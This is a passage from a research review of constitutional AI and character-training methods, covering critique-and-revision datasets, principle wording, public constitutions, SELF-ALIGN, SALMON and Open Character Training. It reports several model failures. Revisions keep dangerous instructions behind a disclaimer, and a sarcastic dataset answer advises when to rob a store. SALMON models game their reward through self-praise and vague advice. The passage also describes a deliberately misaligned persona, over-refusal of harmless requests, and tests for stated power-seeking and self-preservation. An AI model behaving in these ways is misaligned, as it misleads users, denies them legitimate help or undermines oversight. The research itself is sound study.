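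If the critique misses the harm, a better critique prompt or a different critic might help, but if the critique is right and the revision only adds a warning, dataset builders should check the revision prompt. Training on such revisions would teach the student to give dangerous instructions with a disclaimer, and a filter that looks for cautious wording would not remove these examples. Zhang's cleaner would fix neither failure, since it must not change how willing an answer is to help.

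The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. The scores below are from after the removal of refusals.

| Model | Judging whether an act is wrong | Multiple-choice questions on illegal activities | Usual failure in critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama (8B) | 56.2% | 77.4% | Either one, but least often |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 59.4% | 83.8% | Adds warnings, keeps the harm |
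| Gemma-2 (9B) | 71.8% | 81.3% | Does not notice the harm |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 53.7% | 82.1% | Does not notice the harm |

These scores are a poor guide to choosing a generating model. R1-Llama had the lowest score on illegal activities and was close to chance at judging acts, yet it was the best at correcting itself. Gemma-2 judged acts best but often missed the harm in its own answers. Running a few dozen requests through the real pipeline and reading the critiques is a better guide.

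Removing the refusals may also have damaged some models more than others. Qwen2.5 scored 73.7% at judging acts before the removal, but afterwards its answer was almost always that nothing was wrong. That could explain its weak critiques, but not Gemma-2's, whose score fell by only two points. Gemma-2 also had no system prompt, while the other three had one that gave them the role of ethical evaluator during the critique. Because the study used only 90 requests and the set-ups differed, the ranking of the four models is uncertain, but there is stronger evidence that models of nearly the same size can behave very differently.

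### Size or dirty data

Before Zhang's work, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, that models needed at least 22 billion parameters to avoid harmful output when told to. They suggested that smaller models could not follow the instruction well enough or did not grasp concepts such as stereotyping.

*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) lowered that threshold from 22 billion parameters to 3.8 billion within a year and a half. Liu and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypes and tested them on questions about gender and other social biases. Every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters improved, while a 1-billion-parameter model got worse. The 3.8-billion-parameter model, Microsoft's Phi-3, even beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on some of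 the questions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Phi-3's safety training. A minimum size that fell this quickly mostly reflects how well developers train small models.

Choosing an unbiased answer is easier than writing a useful critique, though. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to first explain how to avoid bias, only the 70-billion-parameter model improved on every task. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that their small models benefited most from written critiques. The two results are hard to reconcile, but the tasks differ a great deal.

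There is more direct evidence that the data affects looping. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on different instruction datasets and measured repetition (rep-2) in its output.

| Fine-tuning data | Rep-2 in the data | Rep-2 in the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia-based instructions | 9.7% | 41.6% |
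| Wikipedia-based instructions | 10.3% | 54.1% |

The model is the same in every row, so size cannot explain the differences. The datasets differ in more than repetition, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers randomly hid repeated words from smaller models during training, the models repeated themselves much less. Size also had an effect. In Meta's OPT models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. All these figures come from always choosing the most probable next word, which makes loops more common than in normal use.

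Small models also pick up faults of form very quickly. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) corrupted the training answers of 23 models with up to 4 billion parameters. When a quarter of the answers had their words or letters in reverse order, the models wrote backwards almost every time. They were slower to learn to give irrelevant answers. Larger models were more likely to learn some errors of content, so within this range, being larger did not reliably protect a model from bad data. Reversed text is a much cruder fault than a row of emojis, and the study did not test datasets with less than a quarter of the answers corrupted.

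Large models need clean data too. Meta removed excess emojis and exclamation marks from the training data for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, that version gained nothing from training on its own unchecked code and sometimes got worse. It improved once Meta ran the code and fed the errors back to it. The model needed this help despite being 50 times as large as Zhang's, which suggests that size alone does not produce self-improvement.

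Small models can learn from their own answers when larger models score them. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) removed the earlier safety training from four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each model wrote several answers to every attack, and two larger models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. Training on pairs of answers built from these scores improved safety by 41% on the attack datasets while preserving helpfulness.

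In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used the chat version of Llama 3-8B, the same model family and size as in Zhang's replication. They sampled 64 answers to each jailbreak prompt, had three classifiers vote on which were harmful, and trained the model on one of its own safe answers. The attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 2–3%, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks rose from about 21% to around 80%. Adding an equal number of such harmless prompts, with helpful answers, to the training data lowered that refusal rate to 30–51%.

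In both studies, the small model only had to produce one good answer among several, and other models picked it out. The small model did not have to find its own mistakes. This suggests separating two requirements that Zhang's "self-improvement" combines. Even models with 1 or 2 billion parameters seem able to learn from good answers they wrote themselves. Judging their own answers is harder, and how well they do it depends heavily on their training.

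Dirty data is therefore the better explanation for the loops in Zhang's replication, though the model's small size may have made them worse and DPO could still be a cause. Hugging Face's results with a 7-billion-parameter model also support this explanation, but its recipe differs from Zhang's in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive. A direct test would be to train a small and a large model from the same family on both the raw and the cleaned revisions, and measure the tail-loop rate after SFT and again after DPO. Zhang's released data already includes the cleaned revisions.

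## Writing and choosing the principles

In critique and revision, the principles change the text of the answers. When a judge model compares finished answers, they change only the labels that mark which answer is better.

Changing the labels alone can make a large difference. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives a short list of principles that would explain people's choices between answers. GPT-4o then chose between answers using principles derived from one of two groups' choices. It agreed with Group A's choices 77% of the time when using Group A's principles, but 50% of the time, no better than chance, when using Group B's.

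### Hugging Face's sarcastic constitution

In a variant of its 2024 recipe, Hugging Face altered two of Anthropic's revision instructions so that the answers would imitate Grok, xAI's chatbot. One instruction had told the model to remove anything insensitive, sexist, racist or socially inappropriate; the new version told it to call such things out sarcastically. The other now told the model to reject criminal plans with a bit of humor. Hugging Face released the result as a second dataset, grok-conversation-harmless.

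The published examples have the intended tone, but they aren't all safe. When a user asks about embezzlement, the model opens with "Whoa, there, partner!" and declines to help. When another user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a convenience store, the model mocks the user, then recommends night because fewer people are around. It also mocks someone who only asked for a "Hispanic Word of the Day".

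On the ten-request safety test, the sarcastic SFT model avoided undesirable content nine times and the DPO model ten times. Under the DAN jailbreak, the SFT model avoided it seven times and the DPO model nine times, while the two ordinary constitutional models each avoided it five times. With only ten requests, even the difference between nine and five could be partly due to chance.

Hugging Face found the DPO model over-trained and too snarky, and recommends the SFT model. The shortcut of always treating the revision as the preferred response probably contributed, since DPO would strengthen sarcasm in the revisions just as it would strengthen leftover phrases.

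The experiment does not isolate the effect of the two instructions because Hugging Face also wrote new few-shot demonstrations, including a revision that begins "Oh honey". The configuration it published lists only the two altered principles. The demonstrations may have influenced the tone more than the instructions did.

### General or specific principles

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran a much cleaner comparison at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They tested whether the general principle of doing what is best for humanity could replace rules against particular faults in a model: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication; a taste for risk; and insistence on having its own identity.

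A model wrote questions that test for these five traits, and a 6.4-billion-parameter model answered each question twice. A 175-billion-parameter judge then compared the two answers, using a principle drawn at random from four written for that trait. Kundu and colleagues trained a reward model on the judge's preferences.

The same judge then compared the same answers again, using nine principles about the good of humanity. Under one of them, the judge chooses the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Only the principles differed, so they must account for any systematic difference between the two resulting reward models.

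The specific principles worked slightly better on the traits they targeted. The general ones came close on several traits but did poorly on self-identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. However, the general principles were better at recognising ordinary harmful answers, which neither list had targeted. The test used 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers agreed.

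For the five traits and related ones, the general principles worked well only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters. The judge was the same size in every run, so the smaller reward models failed to learn these traits even though their labels were of the same quality. This is discouraging for replications that use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though small models have improved since 2023. The smaller reward models did learn to recognise ordinary harm fairly well.

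Kundu and colleagues compared three sizes of the model that wrote the answers. The 6.4-billion-parameter model produced better training data than the 22- and 175-billion-parameter models, possibly because its answers were more varied.

They also trained chat models with reinforcement learning. A model trained on the general principles and human judgements of helpfulness was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained on Anthropic's 2022 principles, and it expressed less desire for power or survival. A model trained without the helpfulness judgements became evasive after about 250 steps. The effect of the principles is harder to isolate in the comparison with the 2022 principles than in the first comparison, because the questions behind the labels also differed.

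The main objection to a general principle is that the judge has to decide what "good for humanity" means. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's interpretation will depend on the culture, language and period of its training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to notice before deployment. Specific principles also let readers of a public dataset check a label against the rule behind it.

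### Positive or negative wording

Researchers have also studied how to phrase a principle. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, gathered 185 principles from earlier AI research and psychology and put them all in the form "Choose the response that ...". Llama 3-8B applied each one to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two answers. On average, its choices matched theirs 57.8% of the time, so most principles were only slightly better than chance.

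Two of the researchers labelled each principle as positive ("most helpful") or negative ("least aggressive"). They also labelled each one as describing a trait, such as being reliable, or a behavior, such as not giving advice. The odds of agreeing with people were 27% higher for positive principles than for negative ones, and 5% lower for principles about traits than for those about behaviors.

The paper overstates the first result by describing agreement as 27% more likely, when it is the odds of agreement that rise by 27%. If negative principles agree with people 55% of the time, the odds are 55 to 45, or about 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives 1.55, which corresponds to agreement of about 61%, a gain of six percentage points. By the same calculation, trait wording lowers agreement by about one point.

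Even this gain may have little to do with wording, because the positive and negative principles covered different topics. Many of the negative ones concern caution, such as not giving financial advice, which is little help in predicting which of two ordinary answers people will like. A proper test would phrase the same principle both ways.

Kyrychenko and colleagues trained two models on the same 11,230 conversations from HH-RLHF, one with principles drawn from Anthropic's later list of 58 and the other with only 15 of those principles. They chose the 15 using a statistical method that groups principles that tend to favor the same answers and keeps the most distinct and stable ones.

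| Test | Before constitutional training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| School mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

Dropping three quarters of the principles did no clear harm. This is the paper's most useful result for someone building a dataset, because a shorter list is easier to check and fix.

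The trained models seemed to follow negative principles better than positive ones, the reverse of the earlier result. The 58-principle model's answers beat the original model's 63% of the time when judged on not being aggressive, but only 25% of the time when judged on putting humanity first. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that concrete prohibitions are easier for models to follow. But the lowest score, 23%, was on a principle they class as negative, so a principle's subject may again matter more than its wording.

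The training made the model safer on benchmarks, but when the judge applied the constitution's 58 principles, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 45.5% of these comparisons on average. The judge was again Llama 3-8B, so it is hard to tell whether the low win rate came from the training or the judge.

These results don't justify rewording a constitution from negative to positive or the other way round. They also don't cover later variations, such as first-person constitutions or rules given with reasons.

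### Drawing a principle at random or choosing one that fits

Drawing principles at random adds variety. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic's earlier work found that reward models were more robust when the labels came from several principles instead of one. But many of the principles drawn don't fit the request.

An independent experimenter tried to fix this with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The model first picked up to three problems with its own answer from a list of 13, such as "illegal" or "racist". The pipeline then drew one of Anthropic's 16 principles, with higher odds for principles that covered more of those problems. It also favored narrow principles and problems that few principles covered, so that broad principles about harm would not always be chosen.

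The model found no problem in about 60% of the answers. The experimenter tried both discarding these answers and, as an alternative, falling back on a random principle. All the constitutional models below went through both SFT and DPO, and each stage started from 3,000 harmful requests.

| Choice of principle | MT-Bench | Harm avoided, plain requests | Harm avoided under DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.01 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
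| Fitted, other examples discarded | 5.81 | 10/10 | 4/10 |
| Fitted where possible, otherwise random | 6.15 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| No constitutional training | 6.62 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

The second row may have scored poorly because it had less than half as much constitutional data. The random version and the one that falls back on random principles had the same amount of data, so they are the fair comparison. They differ by only 0.14 on MT-Bench and not at all on safety, so the experiment gives no good evidence that choosing a fitting principle helps.

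The method also depends on the model detecting what is wrong with its own answer, which small models often fail to do. If Mistral does not detect the harm, the pipeline either discards the example or picks a principle at random, so fitting the principle to the example helps least when the critique is weakest.

### Local harms in eight languages

In *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, Bevan (2024) used about 7,000 requests from the Aya red-teaming dataset, which covers Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. Each request has human labels for the kinds of harm involved and for whether the harm is global or specific to a language or culture.

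Bevan replaced the particular harms in Anthropic's 16 pairs of instructions with the labels for each request. If a label was "hate speech", the critique instruction would be to identify ways in which the answer contains hate speech. A translation model then translated the instructions into the language of the request. The instructions direct the model that follows them to the right kind of harm, but that model still has to recognize an insult in Serbian, for example.

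A version of Mistral-Nemo 12B with its refusals removed wrote the answers and revisions. To preserve general ability, Bevan also translated 10,000 examples from the binarized UltraFeedback dataset into all eight languages, and released the resulting 80,000 translations as a separate preference dataset. The training mix was 15% constitutional data and 85% translated UltraFeedback.

GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers to 600 held-out requests.

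| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo with refusals removed | 45% |
| Baseline: SFT on translated UltraFeedback only | 31% |
| Mistral's official chat model | 25% |
| Constitutional SFT and DPO, with critiques | 25% |
| Constitutional SFT and DPO, without critiques | 14% |

Bevan reports that the best model gave 50% fewer harmful answers than the baseline, though the rounded figures in the table give 55%. The baseline had neither safety data nor DPO, so the reduction combines the effects of both. A model with SFT and DPO on UltraFeedback alone would have separated them.

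The version with critiques did much worse than the one without, although Bai and colleagues had found that critiques helped small models. Bevan suspects that poor data quality was the cause, because leftover phrases were more common when the pipeline included critiques.

The best model improved more on local harms than on global ones. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the fitted or translated principles caused the difference, because Bevan did not train a model with Anthropic's original principles or with English data alone. Bevan also had not yet tested helpfulness, so some of the improvement could come from over-refusal.

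### Principles from the public

Bevan's principles still came from Anthropic's templates. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a different experiment, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had already read about or discussed generative AI.

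The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to carry out through training, which left 275.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus:

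$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g, s)$$

Here $s$ is a statement, $g$ runs over the groups, and $P$ is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees. Suppose 98% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49, below the cut-off of 0.723, even though about four in five participants support it. This scoring rule protects the smaller group but also removes the most contested questions. Statements putting the common good above individual rights and statements putting individual liberty first both failed.

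The researchers merged similar statements from the public and reworded them as instructions to a judge. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 principles beside the company's own 58. About half of the ideas overlap. The public list puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles describe good behavior rather than forbid bad behavior.

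Some of the public principles give a judge little guidance, such as choosing the "most worthwhile" or "least scary" answer. One favors the answer most likely to go along with the user's questions "without filter". If the pipeline samples that principle for a request about making a weapon, the judge may prefer the harmful answer.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially disability and physical appearance. The two models were about equally good at mathematics and general knowledge. In conversation, the public model explained why the moon landing was real, while the other declined to answer.

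Crowdworkers found no clear difference in helpfulness. For harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report a barely significant lead of 22 Elo points for the model trained on Anthropic's principles, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Anthropic's 2023 blog post on the same experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference.

The experiment isolates the effect of the constitution well, but with only one run for each constitution, some of the difference could be chance. It may also understate what the public principles can do. Both models trained on the same requests, and Anthropic says this was probably a mistake because some public principles had little to do with those requests. For example, a principle about disability can't have much effect if few requests involve disability. Anyone who changes the constitution should therefore check whether the requests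 still fit it.

The balance of the training data also mattered more than the team expected. Early versions of both models gave so much weight to harmlessness that they could answer "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. The team doubted it could have trained the models without close help from the original developers of Constitutional AI.

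Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project released the public constitution, the anonymised statements and votes, and the code for processing them. This lets others apply a different cut-off or keep the contested statements. The listed releases do not include the trained models or the preference data.

Others have reused parts of this material. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added the principle about disability to Claude's constitution, and credits the principle with reducing stereotype bias. Kyrychenko and colleagues included the 20 statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement in their study of wording, but left out the finished public constitution because researchers had modified the participants' statements.

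The question of who writes the principles has since come up for sovereign models, which countries build for their own use. The Swiss AI Charter is one example of a national list of principles. *Living constitutions* (2026) takes from legal theory the idea that a constitution should change with circumstances and values. A released dataset would then need to record which version of the principles produced each label, because editing the constitution doesn't update old labels.

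## Training on answers written with the principles in view

A shorter method than critique and revision is to have a teacher model answer requests with the constitution in its prompt, then train a student model on the requests and answers without the constitution. Researchers call this context distillation. Anthropic introduced it in 2021, before Constitutional AI.

If the teacher and student start as the same model, the student learns to do by default what it could already do when prompted. If the teacher is a different model, the student also picks up that model's knowledge and writing habits, which are hard to separate from the effect of the constitution. The whole constitution has to fit into the teacher's prompt, whereas a critique needs only one principle at a time.

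### SELF-ALIGN and Dromedary

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues used Meta's base model LLaMA-65B as both teacher and student. They called the method SELF-ALIGN and the resulting assistant Dromedary.

A base model has no chat training, so the prompt had to demonstrate the task as well as state the principles. The prompt contained 16 principles and five worked examples. In each example, the assistant first writes "internal thoughts" that identify the relevant principles. In one, a user asks who is president of the US in 2025. The assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge. It then explains that it cannot predict the answer and suggests checking a current source.

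LLaMA wrote about 367,000 requests, starting from 175 general tasks and 20 examples of questions that models tend to get wrong, such as who will win a future election. It then answered them with the principles in its prompt. The researchers filtered out low-quality answers, which left 258,878 pairs, or about 71%. They then removed the principles, examples and internal thoughts, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA on the remaining requests and answers.

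The trained model beat the prompted one on alignment benchmarks, even though it was trained on the prompted model's answers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to generalization. The filter may also have helped, because it kept some of the prompted model's answers out of the training data.

The project needed fewer than 300 lines of human writing, made up of the 195 seed requests, the principles and the five examples. That count excludes 910 pairs about the assistant's identity, which the team adapted from another project, but it is still far smaller than the 52,000 model-written answers used to train the chat model Alpaca.

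The first version of Dromedary gave answers that were too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without answering the question. The pipeline probably contributed to both problems. The team capped each answer at 256 tokens because the principles and examples took up about 1,800, and one of the 16 principles was to recite relevant paragraphs from sources such as Wikipedia.

To get longer answers, the researchers gave the trained model a second prompt that encouraged them, collected 358,777 responses and trained LLaMA again on those. The answers improved, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness fell from 85% to 83%, a loss the researchers call a "verbose tax". LLaMA had scored 77% before any of this training.

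Dromedary also made things up, against its own principles. Even some hand-picked examples in the paper are poor. When asked to share something positive from its day, the assistant explains that it has no sensors, then says it learned many new things. In its internal thoughts, it had picked the principle on helpfulness but not the one on candor. When asked which narcotic is most lethal, it refuses because narcotics are illegal, though the question is factual. The team never tested which of the 16 principles mattered.

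They released the code, the adapter weights and the synthetic training data, though LLaMA's licence allowed only non-commercial research.

### SALMON: principles as an input to the reward model

Later that year, *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) added a reinforcement learning stage. Its reward model takes a list of principles as input along with the usual request and answer, so developers can change what it rewards by editing the list.

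To produce training data for the reward model, a fine-tuned model answered about 9,800 requests twice each and compared the two answers under each principle separately. The pipeline then drew several principles for each pair and reversed some of them at random. The principle with the largest difference between the answers decided which one was labeled better. Suppose conciseness favors answer A by 1 point and honesty favors answer B by 3. The pipeline labels B as better, or A if it has reversed the honesty principle. A reward model can predict these labels only by using the principles in its input.

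During reinforcement learning, the assistant learned three habits that raised its scores without making it more useful. It gave vague advice instead of solutions, praised its own answers, and added needless lessons after solving a problem. The researchers added a principle against each habit. They report that this worked well, without new preference data or retraining the reward model.

The resulting assistant, Dromedary-2, started from Llama 2-70B. It scored 6.91 on MT-Bench after context distillation, about the same as Meta's chat version of Llama 2 (6.88), and 7.37 after reinforcement learning. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may be due to length, since that training rewarded longer answers.

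The paper lists Dromedary-2 as using six human demonstrations and no human preference labels. But its reward model was first trained on 160,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF, so the claim of no preference labels is true only of labels collected for this project.

### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used a prompted teacher to change a model's personality. This was the first open implementation of what AI companies call character training. Each constitution lists about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous assistant includes being comfortable "acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".

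They wrote constitutions for 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" and misaligned. The flourishing persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first, an idea taken from the general principle that Kundu and colleagues tested. The misaligned persona gives bad advice while seeming helpful. They trained a separate student for each persona from the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, for a total of 33 models.

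The first stage, which the paper calls distillation, uses DPO. The teacher is GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Its system prompt contains the constitution and describes a new AI system with a deep desire to express these traits. The prompt also forbids mentioning the traits or adding disclaimers. The pipeline starts GLM's reasoning with a prewritten commitment to follow the traits. GLM's answer becomes the chosen one, and the student's answer to the same request, generated without the constitution, becomes the rejected one.

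The requests come from LIMA, a small public instruction dataset, and from new prompts written to bring out each trait. Maiya and colleagues wrote several prompts for each statement by hand and used Llama 3.3 70B to generate more. They found that these targeted prompts let the student learn from much less data.

Anyone repeating this stage needs the following settings:

- $\beta$ = 0.1 in the DPO loss, with a batch size of 32;
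- adapters of rank 64;
- a penalty at each token for drifting from the original student;
- an extra loss term, with weight 0.1, that keeps the chosen answers likely.

The extra loss term matters more here than in most DPO runs because another model wrote the chosen answers. The student therefore starts out assigning them low probability, which ordinary DPO can lower further. The paper gives the learning rate as $5^{-5}$, which is more than six times the almost certainly intended $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

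### One question as a preference pair

One of the paper's example questions is whether it is normal to call the police about a neighbor's barking dog. Suppose this question were a training prompt for the nonchalant persona, a relaxed assistant that keeps advice simple.

GLM receives the nonchalant constitution and the question, reasons about how to stay in character, and then answers. An invented example of such an answer is "Dogs bark, it happens. I'd have a friendly word with your neighbor first. If it keeps up, animal control is a better bet than the police." The pipeline deletes the constitution and the reasoning and saves GLM's answer as the chosen answer.

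Llama receives only the question, and its answer becomes the rejected one. The paper prints this answer, a numbered list with bold headings. Its six points cover the reason for the barking, noise rules, talking to the neighbor, animal control, keeping a record and buying earplugs.

Both answers recommend talking to the neighbor and mention animal control. They differ mainly in manner, and only some of the differences belong to the persona:

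| Difference | Chosen answer (GLM) | Rejected answer (Llama) | Part of the persona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | The barking is no big deal | The barking needs careful handling | Yes |
| Amount of advice | Two suggestions | Six points | Yes |
| Layout | Plain sentences | Numbered list with bold headings | Not necessarily |
| Habits of wording | GLM's | Llama's | No |

The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of whole answers, so it cannot separate these differences. If GLM uses fewer lists than Llama in most pairs, the student learns to avoid lists, whether or not the constitution mentions them. Phrases that GLM uses often also appear only in the chosen answers.

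Critique and revision has less of this problem because one model writes both answers. In Hugging Face's dataset, Mistral's tendencies appear in both answers of every pair and largely cancel out, apart from leftover phrases in the revisions. A simple control for Open Character Training would be to have GLM also write the rejected answers, without the constitution. The pairs would then differ only in what the constitution changed, though they would no longer include the student model's own answers.

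A student model could pick up the teacher's careful tone without its judgment. This problem is more serious for a constitution about honesty or harm than for a sarcastic or poetic persona, where style is most of the point.

### Self-reflections and self-conversations

In the second stage, called introspection, the student generates its own training data. After DPO, it answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, which gives 10,000 self-reflections. One prompt asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and another asks for a letter to an earlier version of itself. One of the nonchalant Llama's answers expands its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

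The model also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Half have no set topic, and in the other half the two copies are invited to reflect on themselves. The researchers found these conversations much more varied than the reflections. Including the conversations in training improved the models' writing and reduced degeneration.

The student then trains on all 12,000 texts with SFT. Maiya and colleagues argue that the student learns details from this data that are not in the constitution, because the model invents them. But the model writes the reflections with the constitution in its prompt, and the pipeline removes the constitution before training. This stage is therefore also context distillation, and some of its benefit may come from restating the original list, as the nonchalant Llama's biography does with its "eight guiding principles".

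The team released the code, the training data and the trained adapters for all three students.

### What the tests show about each stage

Chatbots' descriptions of their own personality often fail to match their behavior, so Maiya and colleagues tested which traits a model chooses to show. They gave the model a system prompt with two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instructions to adopt one without naming it. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and GLM-4.5-Air judged which trait it had adopted. From 25,000 such choices, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, which rises when the trait is chosen over another. Each trait appeared in roughly 330 pairings.

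Before training, Qwen tended towards methodical and formal answers, Llama towards colloquial ones, and Gemma towards excitable and even anxious ones. The average rank correlation between the three students' trait lists was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

This shows that training on one constitution can make different models more similar in character. However, all three students learned from the same teacher, GLM, which could make them more alike under any constitution. The teacher can't explain everything, because the misaligned constitution moved preferences in roughly the opposite direction, towards arguing and away from remorse. Training the students on GLM's answers without a constitution would show how much of the convergence comes from GLM. GLM was also the judge, and the researchers acknowledge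 that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

The preference test used only models that had been through both stages, so its results support the pipeline as a whole. The tests of robustness and coherence also included models whose training had stopped after distillation.

To test robustness, the team added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 requests, then used a small classifier to identify the persona from each answer. System prompts usually failed to maintain the persona. Activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction, worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Distillation did better on average, and adding introspection improved it further.

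Some of the eight instructions are requests a user might reasonably make, such as for a neutral tone. A model that stays sarcastic after such a request is robust by this measure, but it also ignores the user. Developers who want a character to yield to reasonable requests would need a different test.

A second robustness test avoids this problem. The original model gives a neutral first answer, the user writes "Tell me more", and the trained model continues. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it identifies every persona correctly, and how often GLM judged the fully trained model's answer more coherent than an alternative.

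| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after "Tell me more", distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after "Tell me more", both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than distillation only | 77% | 75% | 88% |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

These results are good evidence that the second stage helped, but not that introspection was the reason, because that stage also added about 8 million tokens of training to the 6 million used for distillation. Another 8 million tokens of ordinary in-character answers might have helped as much. For Gemma, the lead over a system prompt is within the margin of error.

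The paper understates how much training changed benchmark scores. It reports little effect on five standard benchmarks except under the misaligned persona, which is meant to give misleading answers. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one, and the standard error is only about 1 point. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose by more than 10 points in both cases. Most of the other changes under these two personas were small. All the benchmarked models had been through both stages, so it's unclear which stage caused the drop.

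An independent replication, *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, adds weak support. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on five new personas and completed 47 of 440 planned runs, for about $50 in total. The average score for staying in character rose from 0.57 to 0.79, and the share of adversarial prompts that broke the character fell from 65% to 35%. Scores for reasoning and authenticity fell slightly.

The replication changed the recipe by putting introspection first and DPO last, and it included no capability benchmarks. Its measure of how often a model stays in character without a system prompt also looks lenient, because the model already passed 64% of the time before training, compared with 84% after.

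### Separating principle from style

Several other methods reduce the difference between teacher and student. *Self-supervised alignment with mutual information* compares constitutions instead of models. It trains a model so that its answers depend more strongly on which constitution is in the prompt. A habit that appears under every constitution does not help identify which one was in the prompt, so the training does not reward it. Mistral 7B trained this way, without preference labels or demonstrations, beat the base model in 66% to 77% of comparisons and Mistral's own chat version in 55% to 57%. The method would still strengthen a style associated with one constitution, such as short answers under a strict safety constitution.

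*It's Just a Small Weapon* uses the same model as teacher and student, so the student does not pick up another model's habits at this stage. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote only the questions. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded rule-breaking still taught the models to break their rules, so the effects of this training do not necessarily last.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, built on Open Character Training but replaced its preference pairs with on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer without the constitution. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, then gives its own probabilities for each next token in that answer. Training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two:

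$$D = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v\mid c)}$$

- $v$ runs over the possible next tokens.
- $\pi_\theta(v)$ is the student's probability for that token.
- $\pi_T(v\mid c)$ is the teacher's probability with the constitution $c$ in its prompt.

$D$ is 0 when the two agree. Since both start as the same model, any difference at the beginning comes from the constitution.

The constitutions in this study described a moderate aversion to risk. For example, the agent should take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but turn down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600. For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues trained other models with SFT and DPO directly on multiple-choice gambles. Without the answer menu at test time, these models often reverted to their training template and bet the whole budget. This suggests the models had learned the format along with the preference.

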